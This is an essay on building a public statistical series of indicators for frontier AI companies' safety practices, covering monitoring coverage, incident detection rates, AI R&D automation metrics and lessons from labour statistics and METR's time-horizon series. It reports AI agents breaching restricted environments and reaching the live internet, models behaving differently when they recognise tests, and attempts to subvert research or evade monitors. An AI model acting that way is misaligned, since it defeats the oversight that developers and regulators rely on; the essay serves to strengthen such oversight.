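Both the company and the tester know how many days the tester had, so the custodian can check one account against the other. Few of the other indicators can be checked this way. A company could still inflate its figure by handing over an early version weeks ahead and the final one the day before release, so the count should start when the tester receives a version close to the one the company will deploy. The custodian should publish the shortest period as well as the average, because an average of 12 days could mean that one tester had 20 days and another had four.

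### Security

Delaney and colleagues propose that companies report roughly how many employees and contractors can only query internal models, how many can train them further, and how many can access their weights. The counts would include people with access to the weights of retired models that are still highly capable, and people who can use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safety filters.

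The number of people with access to a model's weights and their share of the workforce can move in opposite directions. If 60 of a company's 2,000 staff have access, the share is 3%. If the company doubles in size and 90 people have access, the share drops to 2.25%, even though 30 more people could steal the weights or have their login stolen. The number matters more for the risk of theft, while the share helps show whether the company has been giving new staff access too freely. Neither figure includes AI agents, which may need very broad access to do research.

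Delaney and colleagues want companies to send regulators details of their defenses against insiders in a confidential annex, because a malicious employee could exploit those details. The custodian may therefore have to withhold part of some security figures it collects. A single headcount probably reveals little, but a breakdown by team or system could show an attacker whom to approach.

A count of known flaws would penalize the companies that look hardest for them. Publishing the percentage of due fixes that are late largely avoids this. A company with 40 serious fixes due and 6 late has a rate of 15%. If it hires more testers, finds twice as many flaws and is late on 12 of 80 fixes, the rate stays at 15%. A flaw that remains open should count again in every later quarter. Otherwise, once a company had missed a deadline, leaving the flaw unfixed would not affect its later rates. A company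 can also lower its rate by giving itself more time or by grading flaws as less serious, so the custodian should publish the deadlines and severity rules next to the rate.

### Monitoring

In August 2026 OpenAI published a technical report on how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Its four-part plan to prevent a repeat included wider monitoring of chains of thought, the written reasoning that models produce as they work. If the aim is to monitor every run in which a model can use tools, the indicator is the percentage of those runs that are monitored, and anything below 100% is a shortfall.

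At the end of October, OpenAI said its monitoring covered all reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations involving models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It also said it monitored all internal traffic from its coding agent, Codex, and "most workloads" of models it judged more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

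METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, each sent a researcher into OpenAI. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports their estimate that about 75% to 94% of internal traffic from agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models was eligible for monitoring. The estimate describes the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding the system during the review, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

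OpenAI's coverage may well have grown by about as much as these statements suggest, from around 85% to 100%, but the two aren't directly comparable. METR and Redwood estimated the share of agent traffic that the system was able to monitor, while OpenAI listed the kinds of work it monitors, including training runs that were not part of the estimate. Tracking coverage over time would require the same definition at both dates.

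The definition of coverage has to specify whether it counts runs or actions. A company that monitors 990 short runs of 100 actions each, but fails to monitor 10 long runs of 9,900 actions each, has monitored 99% of its runs but only 50% of its agents' actions. Long runs give a model more opportunity to do something unexpected, so the custodian should probably publish coverage by action as well as by run.

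The total used to calculate coverage has to come from a source other than the monitoring system. If a team starts runs on machines that the monitor isn't connected to, the monitor's logs will omit them and coverage will look complete. The job scheduler or billing records should include them. "Monitored" also needs a strict definition, because a run can be eligible for monitoring without the monitor reading it, and the monitor can raise an alert that nobody looks at. The Tribune reports that in a September incident, OpenAI's monitoring flagged a model's access to the live internet within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The median of such delays would be a useful supplement, though it can only include violations that someone eventually found.

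High coverage is reassuring only if tests of the company's internal oversight show that the monitoring is hard to evade.

Charnock and colleagues propose that companies report the proportion of changes to their frontier training pipelines that a human expert reviews. The pipeline is the code and data that produce the next model, so an error or act of sabotage there could carry over into it. If this figure falls, more changes are going in unread, perhaps because reviewers are doing less or because AI systems are writing far more changes than the same reviewers can read. The custodian would need to set a minimum standard for a review, since a reviewer can approve a change without reading it.

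### Incidents

Incident counts, which seem the most direct measure of whether safeguards work, also rise when detection improves. Suppose that a company's agents commit 100 serious violations in one quarter, and the company detects and reports 30% of them, or 30. In the next quarter there are 80 violations, but an improved monitor detects 60% of them, so the company reports 48. The published count has risen by 60% while the number of violations has fallen by 20%. With the old monitor, the company would have reported only 24, so publishing this count can discourage companies from improving detection.

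The figure that repairs this is the detection rate. Delaney and colleagues ask companies that use AI monitors to report the fraction of known bad behaviors that the monitor flags, along with how often it raises false alarms. To measure the rate, a company can plant violations in realistic runs and count how many the monitor catches. Dividing the confirmed incidents by the detection rate then gives an estimate of the true number:

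- First quarter: 30 ÷ 0.30 = 100
- Second quarter: 48 ÷ 0.60 = 80

The detection rate has to apply to all runs, including unmonitored ones. If the monitor covers 75% of runs and catches 80% of the violations in them, the overall rate is 0.75 × 0.80, or 60%. This assumes that violations are equally common in monitored and unmonitored runs. If models behave worse when unmonitored, the overall rate is lower.

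Planted violations may also be easier to catch than real ones. If the second quarter's detection rate for real violations were 40% instead of 60%, 48 detected incidents would imply 120 violations, and the situation would have worsened. The custodian should therefore publish the count, the detection rate and a range for the estimated number of violations, and treat small changes in the estimate as noise.

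After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI re-examined millions of past runs and, with hindsight, got better at finding the kinds of behavior involved. It found that some of them had become more common over the course of a training run. If OpenAI had been publishing quarterly counts, the earlier counts would have been too low and could not have been compared with counts made using the improved methods.

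A count also needs a denominator, because a company that runs twice as many agents can expect more incidents even if each agent behaves as before. Incidents should be counted separately by severity, too. Delaney and colleagues recommend a low threshold for including odd behavior in a risk report, so that warning signs surface early. That is sensible for a report that regulators read closely, but a single total would then lump trivial oddities together with serious breaches.

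The last figure for incidents is the time from discovery to disclosure, which can be compared with regulatory deadlines. California's limit is 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models allows between 2 and 15 days, depending on severity. If the average covers only disclosed incidents, a company will look prompt while it holds back its slowest cases. The custodian can correct for this by also publishing how many known incidents are still awaiting disclosure and how old the oldest is, but only if the company tells it about them.

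### Safety resources

Safety work's share of a company's compute can fall even when the amount it receives rises. If safety work uses 10 units out of 100 in one quarter and 12 out of 200 in the next, because the company has started a large training run, its share drops from 10% to 6%. If the company published the share both with and without its largest training run, readers could tell whether a drop came from that run or from a cut in compute for safety work.

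It is harder to decide what counts as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it safer in some ways and also makes it a better product. A company under pressure to show a higher share of safety work can relabel a project without reassigning any researchers, so an outside reviewer would have to classify at least a sample of projects. Personnel records have the same problem. They are also hard to interpret because a fall in the number of safety researchers could mean either that the company has cut safety work or that AI systems now do some of it.

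These figures can be used to check whether a company kept a promise only if it promised a particular level. Otherwise they show how much priority the company gives to safety, which may be useful to know, but no figure would count as a breach.

### Pace and AI R&D automation

Several companies' frameworks set thresholds for the automation of AI research, but define them in terms that don't appear in any company's records. Anthropic's threshold is reached when two years of AI progress, at the average rate from 2018 to 2024, happen in one year. OpenAI's "High" threshold is reached when a model helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant would, compared with how they worked in 2024.

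*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and development. The metrics are meant to show how much of the research AI systems do, whether this speeds up AI progress, and whether safety research speeds up along with the rest. They are also meant to track the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen the gap by producing more code than people can check, or narrow it by giving researchers more time and better tools for checking.

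The metrics fall into four groups. Experimental metrics come from tests on AI systems, survey metrics from questions to researchers, operational metrics from the daily work of research, and organizational metrics from a company's staffing, spending and rules. The researchers rate how feasible each metric is to collect and how sensitive the result would be. The last column of the table shows to whom they recommend each metric.

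| Group | Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity | Recommended to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | 1. AI performance on research tasks | High | Low | Companies |
| Experimental | 2. The same tasks done by AI, by humans and by mixed teams | Moderate | Low to moderate | Companies |
| Experimental | 3. Share of staged sabotage that oversight catches | Low to moderate | Low to moderate | – |
| Experimental | 4. Tests for misaligned behavior | High | Low to moderate | – |
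| Experimental | 5. Yearly fall in compute needed for a given performance | Moderate to high | Low to moderate | – |
| Survey | 6. Staff views on AI use and productivity | High | Low | Companies, third parties |
| Survey | 7. AI use in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High | Companies, governments, third parties |
| Operational | 8. How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate | Companies, third parties |
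| Operational | 9. Defects in AI-generated work, by level of oversight | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | Companies |
| Operational | 10. Attempts by AI systems to subvert research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | Companies, governments |
| Organizational | 11. Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Companies, third parties |
| Organizational | 12. Distribution of compute across activities | Moderate to high | High | Companies, governments, third parties |
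| Organizational | 13. Compute as a share of research spending | High | Moderate | Companies, governments |
| Organizational | 14. Actions that AI systems may take, and the approval needed | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Companies |

Only benchmark results and staff surveys are both easy to collect and low in sensitivity. Companies already publish some of both, but neither measures a company's conduct very directly. Benchmarks contain few of the vague goals and long projects that make up real research, and staff can misjudge how much AI helps them. The figures that measure conduct most directly, such as defects that escaped review and attempts at sabotage, are hard to collect and embarrassing to release. A custodian that relied on what companies volunteered would probably get the less useful half of the listed figures.

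Chan and colleagues advise companies to record how far automation has gone, compare it between safety and capabilities research, and track how it affects oversight. They suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for metrics 7, 10, 12 and 13, possibly as industry-wide aggregates. Third parties such as nonprofits can estimate compute use and researcher numbers from public sources, design surveys, and write software to track how researchers spend their time.

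Some of this advice fits poorly with the ratings. The researchers list AI use in high-stakes decisions among the most feasible starting points for tracking oversight, yet they rate its feasibility as low to moderate because a company must first define which decisions count. They also don't recommend the staged-sabotage tests to anyone, although their recommendations are supposed to focus on neglected metrics. Those tests supply the detection rate, and the count of subversion attempts is very hard to interpret without it. A government that adopted the four recommended metrics would get the count but not the detection rate.

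The researchers say that the metrics are most useful in combination, because none of them tracks automation perfectly and each can make up for some of the others' weaknesses. Metric 13, for example, divides spending on research compute by all research spending. If a company spends $6 billion of an $8 billion research budget on compute one year and $10 billion of $12.5 billion the next, its share rises from 75% to 80%. AI agents may have taken over work that people used to do, but the company may also have trained a larger model, paid more for chips or wasted some of the money.

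Metric 12 helps separate these explanations. Automation is more likely if most of the additional compute went into inference for internal research than if it went into one training run. Internal inference also grows as a company grows, so it has to be compared with inference for customers. The number of researchers is another check, but a weak one. Chan and colleagues expect human work to become more valuable until automation is nearly complete, because AI makes each researcher more productive. Headcount could therefore hold steady or even rise until quite late.

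Oversight metrics also need to be combined. More AI involvement in major decisions may be harmless if the AI systems are reliable, and more defects may be harmless if they occur in unimportant work, but an increase in both would be a serious warning.

Even taken together, these metrics could miss the most important change. AI systems might do nearly all research tasks while progress is still limited by one task that only people can do, such as choosing research directions. Automating that last task could speed up progress a great deal but would barely change the metrics. Most of the metrics also record automation only after it has happened.

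Experts differ on which figures to collect first. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, marks which indicators look especially easy to collect and which look especially valuable. Only three are marked as both: the length of tasks that AI can complete, measurements of research progress, and researchers' own impressions. The distribution of research spending is marked as neither, although Chan and colleagues rate the closely related metric 13 as highly feasible and recommend it to both companies and governments. The workshop's participants also held such different assumptions about how AI research works that new data might not resolve their disagreements. Even if a custodian published excellent figures on automation, people could still disagree about whether a company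 had crossed its threshold, unless the company had first said which figures would count.

### Reports on internal use

Two more proposals cover what companies should report about models they use internally. Delaney and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, would organize the report around two threats, a misbehaving model and a malicious insider. For each, the company would discuss whether the model or person has the means, motive and opportunity to do serious harm. The result would be a safety case, a structured argument that internal use is acceptably safe. Charnock and colleagues instead propose 15 questions about a model's capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance.

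Relatively few items in either proposal are numbers that could be published as a series. Delaney and colleagues include access counts, statistics on staff flagged as possible risks, and the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates, but they let a company omit items if it explains why. This makes sense for an argument about one model, but it would soon leave gaps in a series. Charnock and colleagues prioritize four disclosures because they think these offer large benefits with little burden on companies. Three are descriptions: the behaviors a company watches for and how it would respond, the difference in capabilities between internal and public models, and the safeguards in place. The fourth is a quantity, the share of pipeline changes that experts review.

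The proposals also cover different models. Delaney and colleagues cover only systems riskier than any the developer has released. Charnock and colleagues include every model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as writing training code or evaluating other models, even if the public can use it too. Under the narrower definition, a model can drop out of the figures on the day it is released, even though the company's agents still use it for the same work. A coverage rate could then jump with no change in practice. The wider definition is better for comparing figures over time, although companies would have to keep records on more models.

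Both proposals combine a regular schedule with reports on important changes. Delaney and colleagues want an updated safety case within 14 days if something has undermined the old one, and otherwise a report every quarter. Charnock and colleagues want a report after a significant change or after 90 days, whichever comes sooner. Early reports are useful to a regulator, but if each one starts a new reporting period, the periods will vary in length and the figures will be hard to compare. The custodian could accept early reports and still compute its indicators for fixed calendar quarters.

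The proposals complement Chan and colleagues' metrics on human review. Delaney and colleagues ask how much AI-written code goes into production without human review, and Charnock and colleagues ask for the share of pipeline changes that humans review. Chan and colleagues' metric 9 compares defects at different levels of review. If unreviewed changes had no more defects than reviewed ones of the same kind, a falling share of reviewed changes would be much less worrying.

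### A first set, and whether it is too early

A custodian would do better to start with a few indicators than with all of these. Four criteria seem reasonable for choosing them. The indicator should bear on something the companies have promised, the company should already hold most of the necessary records, someone outside the company should be able to check at least part of the figure, and publishing it should give little help to attackers or competitors. The following five meet these criteria fairly well:

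1. The number of qualifying models that completed the required tests before wide internal use and before release, out of all qualifying models.
2. The average and shortest time that outside testers had with a near-final version.
3. The share of serious security fixes past their deadline.
4. The share of tool-using runs, and of actions within them, that the company monitored.
5. Confirmed incidents by severity, always published with the detection rate.

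Companies are least likely to have records ready for the detection rate, but the incident count is too misleading without it. The number of people with access to weights could be added once the custodian and the companies agree on how much detail is safe to publish. The automation figures would be worth collecting from the start, since a baseline is impossible to recover later, but they are too ambiguous to be evidence of compliance until companies tie their thresholds to them. The shares of compute and staff devoted to safety work can wait until there is an agreed definition of that work.

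One objection is that the science of evaluating AI is too immature to settle on indicators now. Much of the evidence for this comes from evaluators. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that researchers haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively, and that evaluations become less accurate as systems become more complex. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it was very difficult to know whether results hold outside the test setting. Models also increasingly recognize when they are being tested and may then behave differently. Tests become outdated quickly too. Chan and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.6 had already saturated all of Anthropic's cyber evaluations, so those evaluations could no longer measure further improvement.

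This is a strong argument against publishing a single safety score, but it applies much less to most of the five indicators. The number of days a tester had, the share of runs a company monitored, and the number of fixes it finished late can all be measured without being able to predict a model's behavior. These figures show whether the company did what it promised. Even if the tests are poor and need improving, it is still worth checking whether companies run them.

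The objection does apply to the detection rate, because a model that recognizes a planted violation as a test may not behave as it would in real work. It also applies to the list of required tests. An indicator that froze the 2026 list would reward companies for running obsolete tests in 2028, so the custodian should keep the form of the indicator constant and update the list under a published procedure. Toner and colleagues similarly warn that requirements written into law can stay there after they become outdated. They add that strict disclosure duties may give company lawyers more say over what the company shares. Both points are reasons to keep the detailed definitions in a rulebook that the custodian can change faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

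## How statistical agencies build and release a series

Once the indicators were chosen, a custodian would have to produce each figure the same way every quarter, correct it when better data arrived, and give readers reason to believe that nobody had interfered with it. Statistical agencies have long experience with this. US payroll employment, the monthly count of jobs published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, is a useful example because the bureau revises it often and the president dismissed the bureau's head over it in August 2025.

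### From a definition to a published figure

The Bureau of Labor Statistics first defines what a series measures and which population it covers. Payroll employment, for example, is the number of jobs for which an employer paid someone during the pay period that includes the 12th of the month, so a person with two jobs counts twice. The series leaves out agriculture, private households and the self-employed, according to the bureau's *Monthly Employment Situation Report*.

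Next the Bureau of Labor Statistics needs a list of the units it will count. It uses the numbered accounts through which employers pay unemployment insurance tax, sorts them by state, industry and size, and draws its sample of worksites from them. The sample covers about 120,000 businesses and government agencies with more than 600,000 worksites. New businesses can take months to appear on the list, so the bureau uses a model to estimate how many jobs they have added, minus the jobs lost at businesses that closed.

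The short questionnaire asks mainly for numbers of employees, hours and pay. It stays the same every month because new wording can change the answers even when employment has not changed. Federal law does not require employers to reply. In recent years, roughly two-thirds of the expected answers have arrived in time for the first estimate, and more than nine-tenths by the third.

Staff then edit the data, mostly by querying answers that look wrong. A factory that reports 40 employees after reporting 400 may have dropped a zero, or its workers may be on strike. To help identify strikes, the Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles a report on them from public sources before it makes its estimates.

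The estimate itself rests on worksites that answered in both the current month and the previous one:

*This month's jobs = last month's jobs × (matched worksites' jobs now ÷ their jobs last month) + net jobs from openings and closings*

Suppose an industry had 1,000,000 jobs last month and the matched worksites, after weighting, grew from 50,000 jobs to 50,250. The ratio is 1.005, which gives 1,005,000 jobs. If the model adds 1,000 for openings and closings, the estimate is 1,006,000. The bureau then removes the usual seasonal swings, which it models from each industry's past data. Because each month's estimate builds on the last one, a small error in the same direction every month accumulates until the bureau checks the series against a fuller count.

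The bureau publishes the result at 8:30 a.m. Washington time on a date it announces in advance, usually the first Friday of the following month. It revises each figure in the next two monthly releases, mainly to include late answers and corrections, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Current Employment Survey Monthly Revisions*. Once a year it adjusts the series to match employment levels taken largely from unemployment insurance tax records, a step called benchmarking. These records arrive several months after the survey answers but cover nearly every employer.

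Sometimes the concept that a series measures changes, and revising the figures is not enough. In 2003 the bureau adopted a new industry classification, so an industry's figures from before and after the change were no longer comparable. The bureau marked the break in the series and rebuilt many of the older figures using the new classification.

Finally, the bureau publishes its methods and known errors. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *CES Methods Overview Page* links to confidence intervals, benchmark articles and past adjustments for business openings and closings. In mid-2025 the 90% confidence interval for the monthly change in employment was plus or minus about 136,000 jobs, so a reported gain of 73,000 was consistent with anything from a loss of 63,000 to a gain of 209,000. The interval accounts for sampling error, but not for mistakes in the answers or in the list the sample is drawn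 from.

### Rules that keep the government out

In 1971 the Nixon administration stopped the Bureau of Labor Statistics' press briefings on its job figures. Congress responded by holding monthly hearings on unemployment, and the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that sets statistical policy, issued what became Statistical Policy Directive No. 3. The directive covers the country's principal economic indicators, and Brookings' *Principal Federal Economic Indicators (PFEIs)* counts 36.

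Under the directive, agencies set release dates in advance. The president can see the figures early, through the chair of the Council of Economic Advisers, but officials who see them must not disclose them. Nobody in the executive branch may comment publicly until 30 minutes after the release, except agency staff who explain the data. The directive also requires an agency to improve its first estimates or publish later if those estimates differ from the final ones by a lot relative to the normal monthly change.

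Until February 2024, officials had to wait an hour after a release before commenting on it. The Office of Management and Budget's *Update of Statistical Policy Directive No. 3* (2024) halved the wait, although none of the 12 public comments supported the change. Some commenters, including the Bureau of Labor Statistics, feared that a shorter gap would make people suspect political interference. The office replied that markets absorb at least some of the news within seconds and that journalists usually publish well within half an hour. It also acknowledged that it could not easily measure whether the public distinguishes the data from officials' commentary. The 30 minutes run from the actual release, even if it is late. Of more than 3,700 releases in ten years, the office knew of only five that unexpectedly came out 30 minutes or more behind schedule.

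Directives No. 1 and No. 4 and the 2024 Trust Regulation add to these rules. Outside the United States, the main texts are the United Nations' Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics, the European Statistics Code of Practice and the International Monetary Fund's Special Data Dissemination Standard.

| Text | What it forbids or requires |
|---|---|
| UN Fundamental Principles (1994, endorsed by the General Assembly in 2014) | Agencies must choose methods on professional grounds and may use data about a person or firm only for statistics. No specific rule on early access. |
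| US Directive No. 1 (2014) | Agencies must work separately from policy-making and law enforcement, and free of political influence. |
| US Directive No. 3 (1985, amended 2024) | No disclosure before the announced time; no executive-branch comment for 30 minutes afterwards. |
| US Directive No. 4 (2008) | For other official statistics: a published schedule, equal access, and no policy statements in the statistical release. |
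| US Trust Regulation (2024) | Departments must let their statistical agencies decide what to publish, how and when. |
| European Code of Practice (2017 edition) | Early access must be limited, justified, controlled and publicized. The law must state the grounds for dismissing an agency's head, and these may not compromise professional independence. |
| IMF standard (1996) | Countries that subscribe must publish a release calendar, release data to everyone at once, and disclose who in government sees them early and whether ministers comment. |

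The IMF standard is the weakest on early access, because a government can comply by disclosing that its ministers see the figures first. Disclosure still helps readers, who can then discount what ministers said the day before the release. The European code is the only one of these texts that directly addresses dismissal.

The US texts appear to be current. The National Academies' *Principles and Practices for a Federal Statistical Agency* (2025) includes the numbered directives and the Trust Regulation among the rules that govern federal statistics. The government's index, *Laws, Policies, and Guidance Relevant to the U.S. Federal Statistical System*, still listed the 2024 version of Directive No. 3 in August 2026.

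### The dismissal of August 2025

On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added 73,000 jobs in July. In the same release it cut its estimate for May from 144,000 to 19,000 and its estimate for June from 147,000 to 14,000, a total reduction of 258,000. That afternoon President Trump ordered the dismissal of the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and claimed without evidence that the figures were rigged.

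The bureau had revised both months on its normal schedule. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed commissioner in his first term, called the dismissal groundless. He pointed out that the commissioner does not collect the numbers and sees them only a couple of days before publication.

Later releases, under an acting commissioner, made the charge of rigging even less plausible. In early September the bureau cut the June figure again, to a loss of 13,000 jobs. A few days later its preliminary benchmark indicated that employment in March 2025 had been 911,000 lower than the survey suggested. This was only 0.6% of all jobs but about half of the growth the bureau had reported for the preceding 12 months. A small error in the level of employment can thus be a very large error in the change, which users of the payroll series mostly care about.

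The administration did have a legitimate complaint about the size of the revisions, and Directive No. 3 treats large revisions as a reason to improve the first estimates or delay them. E.J. Antoni, the economist whom Trump first nominated to succeed McEntarfer, had suggested suspending the monthly report in favor of slower, more accurate quarterly figures. That choice is defensible, but a government that makes it just after bad news will look as if it is hiding something. The White House withdrew Antoni's nomination at the end of September.

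McEntarfer's dismissal broke none of the rules on release. Trump's statement came hours after the figures, well past the 30-minute limit, and the law allows the president to end a commissioner's four-year term early. The staff kept publishing unwelcome figures, which suggests that fixed procedures protected the series. But the dismissal gives later commissioners a reason to fear large revisions, and if the bureau began avoiding them, outsiders would find that hard to detect.

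Two later events exposed other gaps. During the government shutdown of October and November 2025, the bureau stopped work and missed its release dates. It later collected October's payroll figures from employers, who keep records, but it never published an unemployment rate for that month, because the rate depends on asking households about a particular week. On the evening of 8 January 2026, Trump posted a chart that drew on the next morning's jobs report. The White House called the disclosure inadvertent. Anyone with early access can leak, so the safest rule is to allow as little early access as possible.

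An AI custodian should apply these lessons by fixing the director's term and the grounds for removal in its founding documents. It should publish its revision schedule before it releases the first figure, so that nobody can present an ordinary revision as a scandal. It should also hold enough money to cover several future releases. If it still misses a release, it can fill the gap later for any indicator based on records that companies keep anyway.

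### METR's time-horizon series

METR's time horizon, which measures what AI models can do rather than whether their developers keep promises, is one of the few AI measures that already resemble a statistical series. METR has had to correct it, change its method and deal with the measure no longer working at the top of its range.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, measured in human working time, at which an AI agent should succeed half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length. It then has the agent attempt each task six times, checks the results for cheating, and fits a curve of this form:

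*Probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−b(log h − log t)))*

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do a task, *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is one half. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent can work alone.

METR published the first version of its time-horizon estimates in March 2025. *Time Horizon 1.1* replaced it in January 2026, with a larger set of tasks and new testing software. METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models, and most of the new values fell within the old confidence intervals. But GPT-5's horizon rose from about 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, although the model had not changed. A reader who compared GPT-5's old value with a newer model's value from version 1.1 would have mistaken part of the change in method for progress.

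This was a break in series, and METR handled it much as a statistical agency would, by labeling the two versions, keeping both on its page and measuring some models under both. It left out the other 19 models because some were no longer publicly available, some of the oldest would have needed substantially different software, and others had never been near the frontier. Unlike a statistical agency, which can keep old questionnaires indefinitely, METR can lose access to the models it measured.

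On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in regularization, a setting that limits how closely a fitted curve follows the data. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, published that month, METR put the effect at up to 20% for recent models. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by roughly a sixth, from about 14.5 hours in February to about 12 hours after the correction. The update log on METR's main page gives the correction's date and cause but not its size. An official revision table would list the old and new values for every model, so that someone who had quoted 14.5 hours could see that the figure was out of date.

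The ceiling was a harder problem. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most tasks in the original calculation took people eight hours or less. When an agent solves nearly all of them, there are too few failures to show where its success rate would fall to one half. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, it also added a notice that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, which is much more useful to readers than a precise-looking number.

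METR published its next major update on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled it *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding in the rest of the title that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

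*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Comparing that week with the spring's "at least 16 hours" would not give a valid growth rate, because the tasks are different and the spring value was only a lower bound. Growth rates also depend on the start date. The January version gave a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 but 89 days for models since 2024.

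METR publishes its data and code, so other people can test the series. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested the effect of uncertainty in the human completion times, which is unavoidable when only a few people attempted a task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Individual horizons were much less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, because those tasks would then look shorter than they should. The public data are not enough to check this.

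*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time the task takes humans. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for the models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Analyses like this make the METR series more useful, because readers now know to trust its trend more than any single value and to be careful about treating every doubling as equal.

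Unlike an official statistical agency, METR has no release calendar and does not promise to cover every important model. It publishes an estimate once the model is public and METR is confident in the number. In August 2026 its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as having no published horizon. METR says openly that its capacity is limited, but readers of a series meant to check compliance would need to know whether a value was missing because the custodian lacked capacity or because a company had refused to cooperate.

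### A specimen quarterly release

A release on monitoring coverage could fit on one page. The example below gives the share of tool-using runs that an imaginary developer, Company A, monitored.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Period | 1 January to 31 March 2027 |
| Released | Tuesday 18 May 2027, 10 a.m. Washington time |
| Coverage | 92.0% (9.2 million of 10.0 million runs) |
| Definition | Rulebook version 1, unchanged since the series began |
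| Sources | Monitoring logs for the numerator, job-scheduler records for the denominator |
| Known error | Runs outside the scheduler are missing. If they were 5% of all runs and nobody monitored them, coverage would be 87.4% |
| Revisions | One in the next quarterly release, then one each May after a check against billing records |
| Breaks | None |
| Early access | Company A checks its own entry for factual errors five business days before release, and sees no other company's |
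| Next release | Tuesday 17 August 2027 |

Over the summer, the custodian finds that Company A ran another 450,000 unmonitored tool-using tasks on a computing cluster that was not connected to the scheduler. The numerator stays at 9.2 million, but the denominator rises to 10.45 million, so coverage for the first quarter falls to 88.0%. The August release should print the old and new values side by side and state why the figure changed and who found the missing runs. A company that reports its own omission deserves some credit, even though its figure gets worse.

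The same release gives a first estimate of 90.0% for the second quarter (9.9 million of 11.0 million runs), which includes the extra cluster. A reader still using 92% for the first quarter would conclude that coverage had fallen by two points, when it had risen by two. If the custodian had added the cluster to the second quarter without revising the first, the break in the series would have shown the same false decline.

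The custodian should publish on the announced date even if Company A sends nothing, marking the value "not supplied". After about two years, the custodian could replace the guess about missing runs with the typical size of its past revisions.

Early access needs a different rule from the one for payroll employment. No employer can work out national employment from its own payroll, but Company A knows its own figure before the custodian does. Before the release, the custodian can ask companies not to announce their figures and can keep each from seeing its rivals'. Newsroom America notes that Anthropic has recently gone public. Early access could therefore matter to investors as well as the public, since a sharp fall in monitoring coverage at a listed company might move its share price.

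### Few respondents and short-lived definitions

If one employer in a sample of 120,000 businesses and agencies fails to answer, the Bureau of Labor Statistics can estimate its jobs from similar employers, and the error will usually be tiny. With five AI developers, there may be no similar company to use. Suppose four developers monitored 18 million of their combined 20 million runs, and the fifth reports that it made 20 million runs but not how many it monitored. Coverage for the group could be anywhere from 45% to 95%. The custodian would do better to publish the four known values and name the company whose value is missing than to estimate an average. A confidence interval based on sampling would also mean little, because the custodian is trying to count every run and its errors come from missing or wrong records.

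Having so few respondents also makes it harder to conceal one company's data in a total and gives each company much more power over the series. An employer that leaves the payroll survey barely affects it, but a frontier developer that withdraws could make the group figure nearly useless, and the custodian would know this in any dispute over a definition.

The yearly benchmark also has no obvious equivalent for AI developers. Unemployment insurance records are valuable because they cover almost everyone and employers have to file them for a different purpose. Cloud bills could serve partly as a benchmark when a developer rents its computers, but a developer that owns its data centers would be checking one set of its own records against another. That would catch honest mistakes, such as a forgotten cluster, more reliably than deliberate misreporting.

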